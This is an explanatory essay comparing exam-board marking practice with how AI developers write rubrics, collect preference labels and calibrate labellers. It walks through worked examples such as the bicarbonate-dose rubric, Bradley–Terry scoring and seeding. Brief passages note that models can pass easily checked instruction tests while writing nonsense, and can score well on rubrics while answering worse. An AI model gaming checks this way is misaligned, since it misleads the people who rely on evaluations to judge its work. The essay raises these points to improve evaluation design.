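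Even a clear mark scheme does little if raters don't use it. Rezaei and Lovorn had students mark two essays, with and without a scheme that put relevance first. One essay was well written but off the subject, and the other was relevant but full of spelling and grammar mistakes. The education students preferred the well-written essay with or without the scheme. The business and marketing students preferred the relevant essay without the scheme but rated the two about equally with it. Nobody had trained either group to use the scheme, and the experiment suggests that giving people a rubric doesn't ensure that they will follow it.

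### The cost of easy marking

An exam board could make marking much more reliable by replacing the war essay with sixteen one-mark questions about dates and names. Examiners would hardly ever disagree, but the exam would no longer test whether a candidate can weigh one cause against another. Suto and Nádas found that even in mathematics and physics, the question features linked to marking accuracy included having a real-world context and allowing alternative answers. They warned that removing the questions examiners mark least accurately could also remove skills the exam ought to test.

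AI developers face the same temptation, because some instructions are very easy for a computer to check. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) criticises IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, for using only instructions of this kind, such as word limits and forbidden letters. A model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c". Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, a labelling company with an interest in selling expert judgement, but readers need not trust them to accept this example.

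Expert criteria reduce the problem but do not remove it. When *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no criteria written by experts, the model improved most on style, phrasing and format but still failed some criteria about content and facts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a rubric-trained model covered more of the points in its rubrics but did worse on physicians' criteria.

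If examiners can't mark a question consistently, the exam board can write a better one the next year, and Ofqual (2025) told an MP that it expects boards to do this. AI developers lack this advantage because, although they can choose easier prompts for training, users will still ask difficult ones.

### How developers write rubrics

The best-known rubrics for AI outputs belong to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Writing so many by hand is expensive, so *Rubrics as Rewards* had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each training prompt, working from a reference answer. The model also sorted the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", meaning a mistake to avoid. One way to turn the results into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria a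 response meets and divide by the total:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Suppose one response applies the formula neatly and recommends 780, while another recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working.

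| Criterion | Weight | Full dose with working | Safe dose without working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
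| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The response with the dangerous dose gets almost as much credit as the safe one. Mehta and colleagues warn about this kind of partial credit for answers that are confidently wrong. A rule like AQA's "do not accept" could help by cancelling the credit for the working when the dose is far above the safe amount.

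Adding up points also treats every criterion as separate evidence. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing that estimates one underlying quality from the whole pattern of criteria met. In the standard version, the probability that a response of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

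where $b_j$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A criterion that good and bad responses meet equally often has an $a_j$ near zero and hardly affects the estimate. Models trained this way met slightly more criteria overall than models trained with a standard method (1.7 percentage points), and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard ones in medicine and science. However, the method assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. This may not hold for the bicarbonate question, where a model can be good at arithmetic and bad at medicine.

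The content of the rubric seems to matter more than the weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the importance labels from the criteria did no harm, but a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than criteria written for each prompt, because it missed what the prompt required. On HealthBench, models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric-writer had seen an expert's reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so AI-written ones were about as good when based on an expert's answer.

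### One overall judgement or several

A rater can score each criterion separately or make one overall judgement with all the criteria in mind, which is called holistic scoring. The exam evidence favours neither method. Çetin had novice raters mark essays both ways and found that the correlation between two raters' scores was highest when both marked holistically and lowest when one marked holistically and the other scored each criterion separately.

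In an International Baccalaureate trial of the two approaches, 16 markers graded 40 essays. They matched the definitive grade more than half the time with holistic criteria and about a third of the time with the old, separate criteria. But chance matches were more likely under the holistic scheme, because 80% of its definitive grades were C or D, against 55% under the old one. If the definitive grades were split evenly between C and D and evenly among the other three grades, and markers gave a C or D 70% of the time under both schemes, random grading would match about 30% of the time under the holistic scheme and 24% under the old one. Luck therefore explains only part of the improvement. The trial was small, though, and a scheme that puts four essays in five into two grades gives universities less information about each candidate.

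In AI training, *Rubrics as Rewards* got its best results overall by giving an AI judge the full list of criteria and asking for a single score out of ten. This resembles a levels-based scheme with indicative content. The judge can give a dangerous dose more weight than neat working, which the sum in the bicarbonate example can't do. But the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the score.

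Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared AI judges with people on school essays and on instruction-following. Agreement tended to rise when the AI judge received representative examples and background information, and to fall when the criteria were complex. But the same changes could help one model and hurt another. On a measure of how similarly two raters rank the same work, they raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice on one essay question from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51. Both models are now old, but the difference between them is a reason to test a rubric on the judge that will use it.

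### Do specific criteria make experts agree?

HealthBench provides the largest test of whether experts agree when they apply rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

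Disagreement depended little on which physician was judging. The criterion physicians were applying explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and value-laden wording such as "appropriate" explained about 1%. Missing or unclear information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. They also disagreed in only 13% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, perhaps because they could agree that a response should admit the uncertainty.

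Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone would do little to raise agreement. Their data can't fully support this, because the analysis covers only 34 criteria, all from the same project. The differences in wording among those criteria mattered little, but a very different rubric might still raise agreement. The result on missing context is more useful, because a developer could ask for the patient's age or medication to be in the prompt, or tell raters what to assume when it is missing.

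Other studies suggest that agreement depends on what a criterion is about. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria and agreed least about content, such as the motivation and the methodology. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose between reports in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, and kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). By the formula for accuracy given earlier, experts who agree this often could each be right about 83% of the time, and a model that had learned the right answers would match each expert equally often. The paper is therefore too pessimistic in treating 71.4% as a practical limit for a model trained on the labels.

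One striking result favours specific criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for judging health advice with structured yes-or-no questions, and the automated grader's agreement with medical experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. However, the new rubric differed in content as well as form, so greater precision may not explain all of the improvement.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the effect of clarifying rubric criteria. They had five AI judges apply rubrics to summaries, medical conversations and dialogues, and identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria chosen at random. For the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on a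 measure that corrects for chance, while rewriting the random criteria had almost no effect. But the judges did not agree more with human experts. On the other two datasets, agreement between the judges did not clearly improve.

The AI judges had probably settled on a shared reading of the criteria that differed from the experts'. When an exam board clarifies a mark scheme, the principal examiner decides what it should have meant. Han and Kim's procedure had nobody in this role. Specific criteria can therefore make judges' scores more reliable without making them more valid, unless someone who knows the intended standard chooses the new wording.

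Mehta and colleagues report that rubric writers at Surge AI read several responses, restate what the user wanted and why, and then write criteria to fit. If someone reading an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish, a rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. A second expert reviews the criteria, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The rubric writer also marks a response by hand, checks that the AI judge gives the same verdict, and then edits the response so that the verdict should change, to test whether it does. One criterion required poems to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The rubric writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed opening consonants.

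Mehta and colleagues break a task into the smallest criteria that are still meaningful. They keep "recommends a safe dose" as one criterion, for example, because splitting it into naming the drug, giving a number and giving a unit would reward an answer that got only the number wrong. Training on such rubrics raised a small model's pass rate on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points. That gain is measured against the same model before training, so it doesn't show how much each of these rules contributed.

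### Standardisation and calibration

Standardisation, in which examiners mark common examples and discuss the differences, usually ends with a qualifying test. In large American testing programmes, raters often have to pass a shorter test, called a calibration test, before each shift. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, recommends including unusual responses among the examples. It doesn't recommend one pass mark for every programme, because the right threshold depends on what the scores are for.

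Discussion may be the least important part of rater training. The Ofqual review describes an experiment by Baird, Greatorex and Bell in which examiners agreed about equally well whether they attended a meeting led by a senior examiner, a meeting where the group reached its own consensus, or no meeting. In another study, face-to-face training took three times as long as online training and produced no better marking. Examiners still value meetings, but raters' opinions are a poor guide to what improves their marking. When Knoch gave raters feedback on their marking, about 70% either liked it but did not improve, or improved but did not like it.

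Most of these studies used experienced examiners, who had little room to improve, so the studies don't show that a labeller who has never used a rubric can do without discussion. The choice of examples can matter. Xi and Mollaun trained raters for an English speaking test with more recordings of people whose first language was an Indian language, and this significantly improved the raters' scoring. By the same logic, a labeller who will judge medical answers should practise on medical answers.

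Recalibrating raters costs money, so it is useful to know how often they need it. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. Calibration on the first day remained effective for at least three days of scoring, so daily calibration tests may be unnecessary. However, the mix of essays differed slightly from that in live scoring, and new raters might forget their calibration sooner.

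Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new raters for longer. On average, the raters became more accurate with experience, though some improved more than others. An extra training session with a mentor raised their accuracy by about 6% on calibration essays, but by less on monitoring essays, which are pre-marked and hidden in live work. Choi and Wolfe found that the difference could arise because calibration is also used to decide who can score. If raters who fail the test can't score that day, much of the poor scoring that training would have prevented never reaches the live essays.

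A developer should therefore be careful about judging labeller training by test results. A rise in test scores may overstate the improvement in the labels if the test was already keeping out the weakest work. But a test that nobody fails, or that labellers take only once when hired, can't keep weak work out of the data in this way.

### Teachers, contractors and experts

Examiners in England have, on average, 10 years' experience of examining and 20 of teaching, according to research Ofqual published in 2023. Labellers often work on short contracts and may move from coding to poetry to medical advice within a few weeks. However, the evidence on examiners suggests that a background in teaching matters less than one might expect. The 2014 review cites research by Meadows and Billington in which trainee teachers marked short questions, some requiring considerable judgement, about as reliably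 as experienced examiners. Royal-Dawson and Baird found that people did not need teaching experience to mark even fairly long answers in English.

These markers had a mark scheme written by people who knew the subject, and most knew it well themselves. Expertise matters more when a rubric leaves out some of what its writers know. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) asked members of several communities how to judge AI images of objects important to them, and turned their answers into criteria. When a researcher who had not met the participants applied the criteria, agreement with another rater varied widely and was especially low for the guide cane that some blind people use. Community members had relied on visual details that were missing from the written criteria.

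Developers can't wait for labellers to build up ten years of experience, so they screen applicants. Ouyang and colleagues tested them partly on how often they ranked responses in the same order as the researchers. This resembles a qualifying test for examiners, and it works well when labellers judge factual accuracy or apply a written rubric. For matters of taste, it selects people who share the researchers' preferences, so later agreement between labellers will partly reflect how the developer chose them.

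*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house labellers, who had been through several rounds of training, with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses to prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other called the pair equal. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether either response was better, and forcing both groups to choose would have hidden this.

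The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. It agreed with the trained group 64% of the time and the public group 44%. This suggests that the trained labellers noticed something the others missed, but it could also mean that they shared GPT-4's preferences. The groups differed in education, training and employer, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Trained labellers also aren't always the better choice. A developer needs people who can follow a proof to judge whether it is correct. But when the task is to judge which of two replies would calm someone panicking about a presentation, years of training in a rubric may make labellers less like the people who will read the reply.

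## Giving marks versus comparing pairs

An examiner with a mark scheme judges each script against a written standard. In comparative judgement, which some researchers have proposed as a replacement for marking, a judge only decides which of two scripts is better. A statistical model then combines many choices by many judges to place all the scripts on one scale. The preference labels used to train AI are also choices between pairs, and developers turn them into scores with the same model, called Bradley–Terry. Research on comparative judgement is therefore a fairly direct test of how developers collect most of their human data.

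### From Thurstone to Pollitt

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the theory in 1927. He wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes or the quality of handwriting. As Bramley (2007) explains in *Paired Comparison Methods*, Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a normal curve around the object's position on a scale. A judge picks whichever object makes the stronger impression. The closer two objects are on the scale, the more their curves overlap, and the more often judges pick the lower one.

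The proportion of wins therefore shows how far apart the objects are. In the simplest version of the theory, if script A beats script B in 84% of comparisons, A is one unit above B, because 84% of the area under a normal curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its average. The Bradley–Terry model uses a curve of almost the same shape with a simpler formula.

Judges don't have to compare every script with every other, which would take 1,770 comparisons for 60 scripts. If A beats C 88% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A is 2 logits above C and B is 1 logit above C. A should then beat B 73% of the time, even if no judge has compared them. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects the two scripts. If a script wins all its comparisons, the results don't show whether it is slightly better than the others or far better.

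British exam boards began using pairwise comparison in the 1990s to check whether their grades were equally demanding. In a 2004 paper, *Let's stop marking exams*, the method's main advocate, Alastair Pollitt, proposed using it to grade candidates. Supporters argue that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one thing against a standard in their heads. They also point out that a judge's harshness doesn't affect the result.

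### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose that labeller $j$ reads response A. The impression it makes depends on its quality $\theta_A$, the labeller's severity $\rho_j$ and a random error $e$:

$$D_{jA} = \theta_A - \rho_j + e_{jA}$$

The labeller chooses A over B if A makes the stronger impression, so the choice depends on the difference:

$$D_{jA} - D_{jB} = \theta_A - \theta_B + e_{jA} - e_{jB}$$

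When a labeller compares two responses, their severity cancels out because they are equally harsh on both. The statistician David Andrich pointed out in 1978 that this follows from the design of the task, whatever model the analyst uses afterwards. Severity also cancels out of the difference between two ratings if the same labeller gave both, but not if different labellers did.

Now suppose that the labeller also likes long responses and tends to choose whichever response comes first. If $L$ is the length of a response, $w$ is the strength of the taste for length and $f$ is the advantage of coming first, then with A shown first the difference is

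$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + w(L_A - L_B) + f + \text{error}$$

A labeller's preference for longer responses still affects comparisons when the two responses differ in length. If A is better by 0.5 logits, an unbiased labeller will choose it 62% of the time. If B is 200 words longer and the labeller's preference adds 0.4 logits per 100 words, A's advantage becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 logits, and the labeller will choose A only 43% of the time. A preference for confident-sounding answers biases comparisons in the same way, as does harshness towards one kind of response, such as refusals.

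Position is easier to deal with, because a developer can shuffle the order of the responses. If coming first is worth 0.3 logits and length has no effect, the labeller will choose A 69% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. The average is 62%, about what it would be if position had no effect. Shuffling doesn't remove the effects of length or confidence, because they are part of the response itself.

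Similar tastes affect exam judges. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), cite an early study in which judges compared videos of candidates in an English speaking test. The candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities influenced the judges to some extent. Bramley warns that although comparison allows for differences in how severe judges are, they must still share an idea of what makes one script better.

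### Ofqual's test of three methods

*Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017) tested marking, ranking and paired comparison for Ofqual on three AS history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners ranked the same 60 answers, using six or seven example answers as reference points. Each examiner also judged 60 random pairs. For both tasks, they used a diagram of the qualities of a good answer instead of the mark scheme. Six to eight examiners, some of whom also did the other tasks, had marked the answers in the usual way for another study.

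The three methods gave very similar rank orders. Correlations between them ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, and the lowest were between paired comparison and marking. No method was clearly better at predicting how candidates did on their other history paper, since the average correlation was between 0.56 and 0.58 for all three.

These orders combined the judgements of whole teams, and individual examiners agreed much less. The average correlation between two examiners was 0.53 when they marked and 0.52 when they ranked. This is evidence against the idea that people are more consistent when they can compare answers, but it is not conclusive. Most of the examiners who ranked the answers had never marked that paper, and they might have done better with more experience.

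Each paired comparison took about five minutes on average, so the 705 comparisons for one question took about 60 hours, whereas one examiner could rank all the answers in about 15. Holmes and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by dropping comparisons at random. About 130 comparisons, or 11 hours, predicted the other paper as well as one examiner's marks did. But with so few comparisons the statistical model was close to failing, so an exam board would need a safety margin. The researchers also had no timings for the marking, so they assumed that it took about as long as ranking.

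Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018) said only that more research could be worthwhile. A practical obstacle is that a candidate can't see why an answer came 23rd out of 60. Holmes and colleagues suggest that reviews of marking would become unnecessary, because each position would reflect the choices of many judges. Using many judges would protect candidates from one harsh examiner, but a candidate who suspected that the judges had all favoured long answers would have no mark scheme to cite in a challenge.

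### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Studies of comparative judgement usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in scores is real:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

In the Ofqual study it was almost 0.9. This is not comparable with a correlation of 0.53 between examiners, because it describes scores based on more than 20 comparisons per answer, while the 0.53 describes single examiners.

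Some of the highest reliability figures come from adaptive systems, which use earlier results to pair scripts of similar quality, because judges reveal little by choosing between an excellent script and a terrible one. However, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random.

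As an extreme example, suppose that 100 scripts are equally good and the judges decide by tossing coins. After one round, 50 scripts have won and 50 have lost. If the system then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups are those from the first round, all of which the winners won. The model will therefore score the winners far higher. With random pairing, many first-round winners would later lose to first-round losers, and the false gap would shrink. Real systems don't separate scripts so strictly, but any tendency to do so can spread the scores too widely. If the average squared standard error is 0.5 and this effect raises the variance of the scores from 4 to 16, the reported reliability rises from 0.88 to 0.97 although the judges are no more consistent.

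The same thing happened with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of GCSE English essays and 0.70 for a non-adaptive one. When judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, reliability was 0.82. Yet the non-adaptive scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Richard Kimbell, one of the developers of the adaptive method, has since acknowledged the problem in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*.

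An AI developer who uses early labels to decide which responses to compare next could make the same mistake. A safer check is how well the scores predict labellers' choices on random pairs left out of the fitting.

### Is it just more judgements?

Comparative judgement differs from ordinary marking in several ways. Judges compare essays, several judges see each essay, and a model adjusts for differences between them. To separate the effects of these differences, Benton and Gallacher used 150 GCSE English essays. Judges had compared the essays in random pairs, about 13 times per essay, and 17 other examiners had each marked them in full. For every comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up one examiner's marks for the two essays and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark, or chose the winner at random if the marks were equal. They then fitted the usual model to these artificial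 comparisons.

The artificial comparisons predicted candidates' results in other English assessments about as well as the real comparisons did, so seeing two essays side by side had not improved the judgements. The advantage over a single mark came from more judgements and from the statistical model. Almost half of that advantage disappeared when Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for severity and spread. They also found no sign that judges who compared essays favoured long ones more than the principal examiner did.

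Comparing the essays took about as long in total as marking every essay three times, but predicted other results only as well as marking every essay twice. Each comparison was quick, taking 3.5 minutes for two essays, whereas examiners' own estimates implied about seven minutes to mark one. But a choice between two essays contains less information than a mark out of 40, so the model needs many choices.

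Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested whether marking could be made quicker instead. In their "levels-only" method, examiners choose a level for each of two criteria but not a mark within the level. The table shows the results for GCSE English essays, with the time scaled up to 1,000 essays. The last column is the correlation with the candidates' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

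| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.58 |

Three quick marks predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. The 2021 experiment used different essays for each method, and the differences between levels-only marking, comparison and ranking were not statistically significant. Three levels-only marks did predict significantly better than one full mark. Together with Benton and Gallacher's result, this makes it hard to argue that comparison is a better use of an examiner's time, at least for English essays.

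The case for comparing pairs is stronger in AI labelling than in exam marking. An exam board has to place every script on a common scale, which takes many comparisons. But a developer may only want to know which of two replies to the same prompt people prefer, and a labeller can show that directly with one choice.

### Ratings and preferences from the same project

Ratings and preferences can disagree, so a developer choosing between them has to consider more than which is cheaper to collect. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both in *Peering Through Preferences*. People rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, from 1 to 7, and also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the preferred one, and found that the ratings and the preference did not match in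 58% of 500 comparisons.

This figure exaggerates the conflict. Bansal and colleagues counted a mismatch whenever one method gave a tie and the other did not. Ties are common on a 7-point scale, especially as people gave many responses full marks. If 40% of pairs tied on ratings and labellers called only 10% equal, at least 30% would mismatch even if nobody had changed their mind. They also do not show that the same person gave both judgements, and people often disagreed with each other even when they were all comparing pairs. One labeller matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when either the labeller or the majority, but not both, called the pair equal.

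GPT-3.5, which the researchers also used as a labeller, gave both ratings and preferences itself, and the two did not match 59% of the time. Differences between labellers can't explain that. But the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its preference after they swapped the order of the responses, so some of these mismatches reflect its sensitivity to position. It remains unclear how often one person's ratings contradict that person's preferences.

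The mismatched pairs were mostly close ones, but people also tended to favour highly detailed responses when rating and accurate ones when comparing. This may be because two responses can contradict each other on a fact, which alerts the labeller to a mistake they would not notice from either response alone.

The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the preference-trained system improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the preference-trained system improved by 4 points and the rating-trained one by 5. A developer who trains on preferences and evaluates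 only with preferences may therefore overestimate the benefit.

GPT-3.5's 24,600 ratings cost \$150, or about 0.6 cents each, and its 46,500 preferences cost \$600, or about 1.3 cents each. Preferences cost twice as much because the researchers asked for each one in both orders. The gap widens when a prompt has several responses. Rating five responses costs about 3 cents, but comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents. Bansal and colleagues give no equivalent costs for people. In Walland and Benton's experiment, comparing two essays took 3.7 minutes, while a levels-only mark took 3.1 and a full mark 8.9, so the relative cost of human ratings and comparisons depends heavily on how detailed a rating the developer wants.

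### Scores for different prompts

Subtracting one score from another removes a labeller's severity, but it also removes information a developer may want about how good the responses to one prompt are compared with the responses to another. Because only the difference between two reward scores matters, adding the same number to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. A reward model could score two good poems 10 and 9 and two bad answers about tax 20 and 19, and still predict both preferences correctly.

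In an exam study, chains of comparisons connect all the answers, but in most reward data both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so comparisons never link one prompt's responses to another's. Many pairs also have only one label, so the reward model has to estimate both the gap between the two responses and the overall level of scores for that prompt from what it has learned on other prompts.

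This does not matter when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. It matters when the developer wants to keep, for instance, the best 30% of responses in a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied this task using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When a reward model learns from ratings, its average squared error on a prompt has two parts:

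$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the score minus the rating for response $j$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors. The first part measures errors in the differences between responses to the prompt. The second measures the error in the prompt's average score, which preference labels can't measure.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with both parts, with only the first part, and with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version with only the first part correctly ordered 76.1% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 75.3% for the version with both. But the top 30% of responses it selected across all prompts were 0.12 points worse on average than those selected by the version with both. Shuffling the average ratings made the selected responses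 worse by a similar amount. Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs, which common benchmarks measure, could therefore pick the wrong one for filtering data.

Reward models trained on preferences still learn something about how the overall quality of responses differs between prompts. The researchers took six published reward models, three of them trained only on preferences, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a model trained on preferences. Presumably the features that make one answer better than another also help indicate when all the answers to a prompt are good. In a preliminary test, however, language models trained on the better selections were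 not noticeably better.

Adding ratings also brings back the problem of labeller severity. If a harsh labeller rates every response to a prompt, the prompt's average will be too low, and the reward model will learn to score those responses as worse than they are. The developer would then need different labellers to rate some of the same responses, so that the ratings can be corrected for severity.

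Exam boards have dealt with a similar problem by comparing scripts that answer different questions. In the studies Bramley describes, senior examiners considered how demanding each board's papers were, then compared scripts from different boards at the same grade boundary. A labeller could likewise judge which of two responses handles its own prompt better. A few such comparisons would link the separate groups of responses, although people may not be able to choose consistently between a good poem and a good answer about tax.

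### Linking prompts with a shared rubric

Another option is to use comparisons to order the responses to each prompt and a rubric to set the level of their scores. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to search engines, with queries in place of prompts and documents in place of responses. An AI judge compared the documents found for each query, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its preferences into scores. The judge also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document. The easiest was whether the document was on the right topic, and the hardest was whether it treated the topic in depth.

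The calibration uses the formula from educational testing that Yazdani and colleagues applied to rubric criteria, but gives each query its own shift $\alpha_j$ and stretch $\tau_j$. For document $i$ and query $j$, the probability of a yes to question $c$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the score from the comparisons. The question's difficulty $\beta_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ are the same for every query, so only the shift and the stretch can account for differences between queries.

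Suppose the best document for each of two queries scores 1, and $\tau_j$ is 1 for both. If the documents for the first query usually answer it directly and those for the second usually don't, the fitted shifts might be 0 and −2, giving calibrated scores of 1 and −1. For the question about direct answers, $\gamma_c$ was 1.16 and $\beta_c$ was 0.71, so the first document would have a 58% chance of a yes and the second a 12% chance. The calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, because it moves and stretches all of the query's scores together.

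Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people, who could not see the AI judge's scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.54 before calibration and 0.80 afterwards. Stretching the scores mattered as well as shifting them, because $\tau_j$ varied about threefold between queries. The same gap between two documents' original scores could therefore mean a much larger difference in relevance for one query than for another.

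Nobody has yet shown that this works for reward data, where prompts vary more than search queries do. Five questions that suit every search are easier to write than five that mean the same thing for a poem, a medical question and a request for code. The earlier finding that general criteria work worse than criteria written for each prompt may matter less here, because comparisons would still decide which response to a prompt is better. A more serious risk is that the judge applies the shared questions more strictly to some kinds of prompt than to others. The calibration would then make the scores too low for every response to the prompts judged more strictly.

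## Hidden pre-marked items as a check on raters

A rater who passes a qualifying test may later become bored or rushed, and a statistical model cannot recover a judgement the rater never really made. Exam boards therefore keep testing examiners while they mark, by hiding answers with known marks in their normal work. AI developers can do the same with labellers, but many preference labels have no known right answer, which affects which items developers should hide and how many they need.

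### How seeding works

Before marking begins, senior examiners choose the seed items from the candidates' answers and agree their definitive marks. Software then gives the seeds to examiners at intervals they can't predict. Rhead and colleagues put the typical rate at about 5% of an examiner's work, so someone who marks 500 answers will mark about 25 seeds. Some boards use single answers as seeds and others use whole scripts. The candidate who wrote the seed gets the definitive mark, whatever mark the examiner gives it.

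The software compares the two marks and ignores any gap within the tolerance. *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira's study for AQA, lists tolerances similar to those AQA used for short-answer papers. Examiners had to match the definitive mark exactly on questions worth up to three marks. They could be one mark out on questions worth four to six marks, and two marks out on questions worth more.

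An examiner who goes outside the tolerance may get guidance or may have to stop. According to Ofqual, the board retrains and checks a stopped examiner before letting them continue, and it may also correct marks they have already given. The Welsh exam board WJEC applies this question by question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. Examiners mark eight seeds for each question, and those who fall short on one question can't continue with it until they have discussed the problem with a senior examiner. Some never return to that question but go on marking others. A developer could likewise stop a labeller who judges code badly from rating code, but let them keep rating poems if they judge those well.

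Seeds give a more independent check than the older method, in which a team leader reviews a sample of marked work. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) points out that team leaders tend to agree with the marks they see. With a seed, neither the senior examiner nor the examiner being checked sees the other's mark. The same is true of the two examiners in blind double marking.

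### How many seeds a board needs

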